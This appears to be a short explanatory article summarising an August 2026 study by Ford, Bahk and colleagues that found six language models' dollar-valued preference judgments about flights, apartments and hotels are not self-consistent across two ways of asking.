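Developers can avoid tired or distracted annotators by asking a language model what a person would prefer, but the model's judgments can also contradict one another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues audited six models by giving them short descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for an option, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the person would pay $500 for one flight and $400 for another, and both cost $300, raising the first flight's price by $100 should make the two equally attractive.

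The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. For five of the six models, no set of dollar values fitted the averages in any of the nine groups of questions. For the sixth, no set fitted in four of the groups. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two kinds of question led to clearly opposite choices in 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model.

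Repeating the questions wouldn't remove a systematic difference between two ways of asking them, because averaging removes only random variation. A language model can therefore give nearly the same answers each time a question is repeated and still produce contradictory weights from the two ways of asking, much like a person who always chooses the option on the left.

Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, so their audit can't show whether the models are more or less consistent than the people they would replace. The audit also tested dollar amounts instead of pairwise choices. The researchers recommend checking a model's judgments against those of real people where possible, but that still requires human answers and knowing how consistent those answers are.
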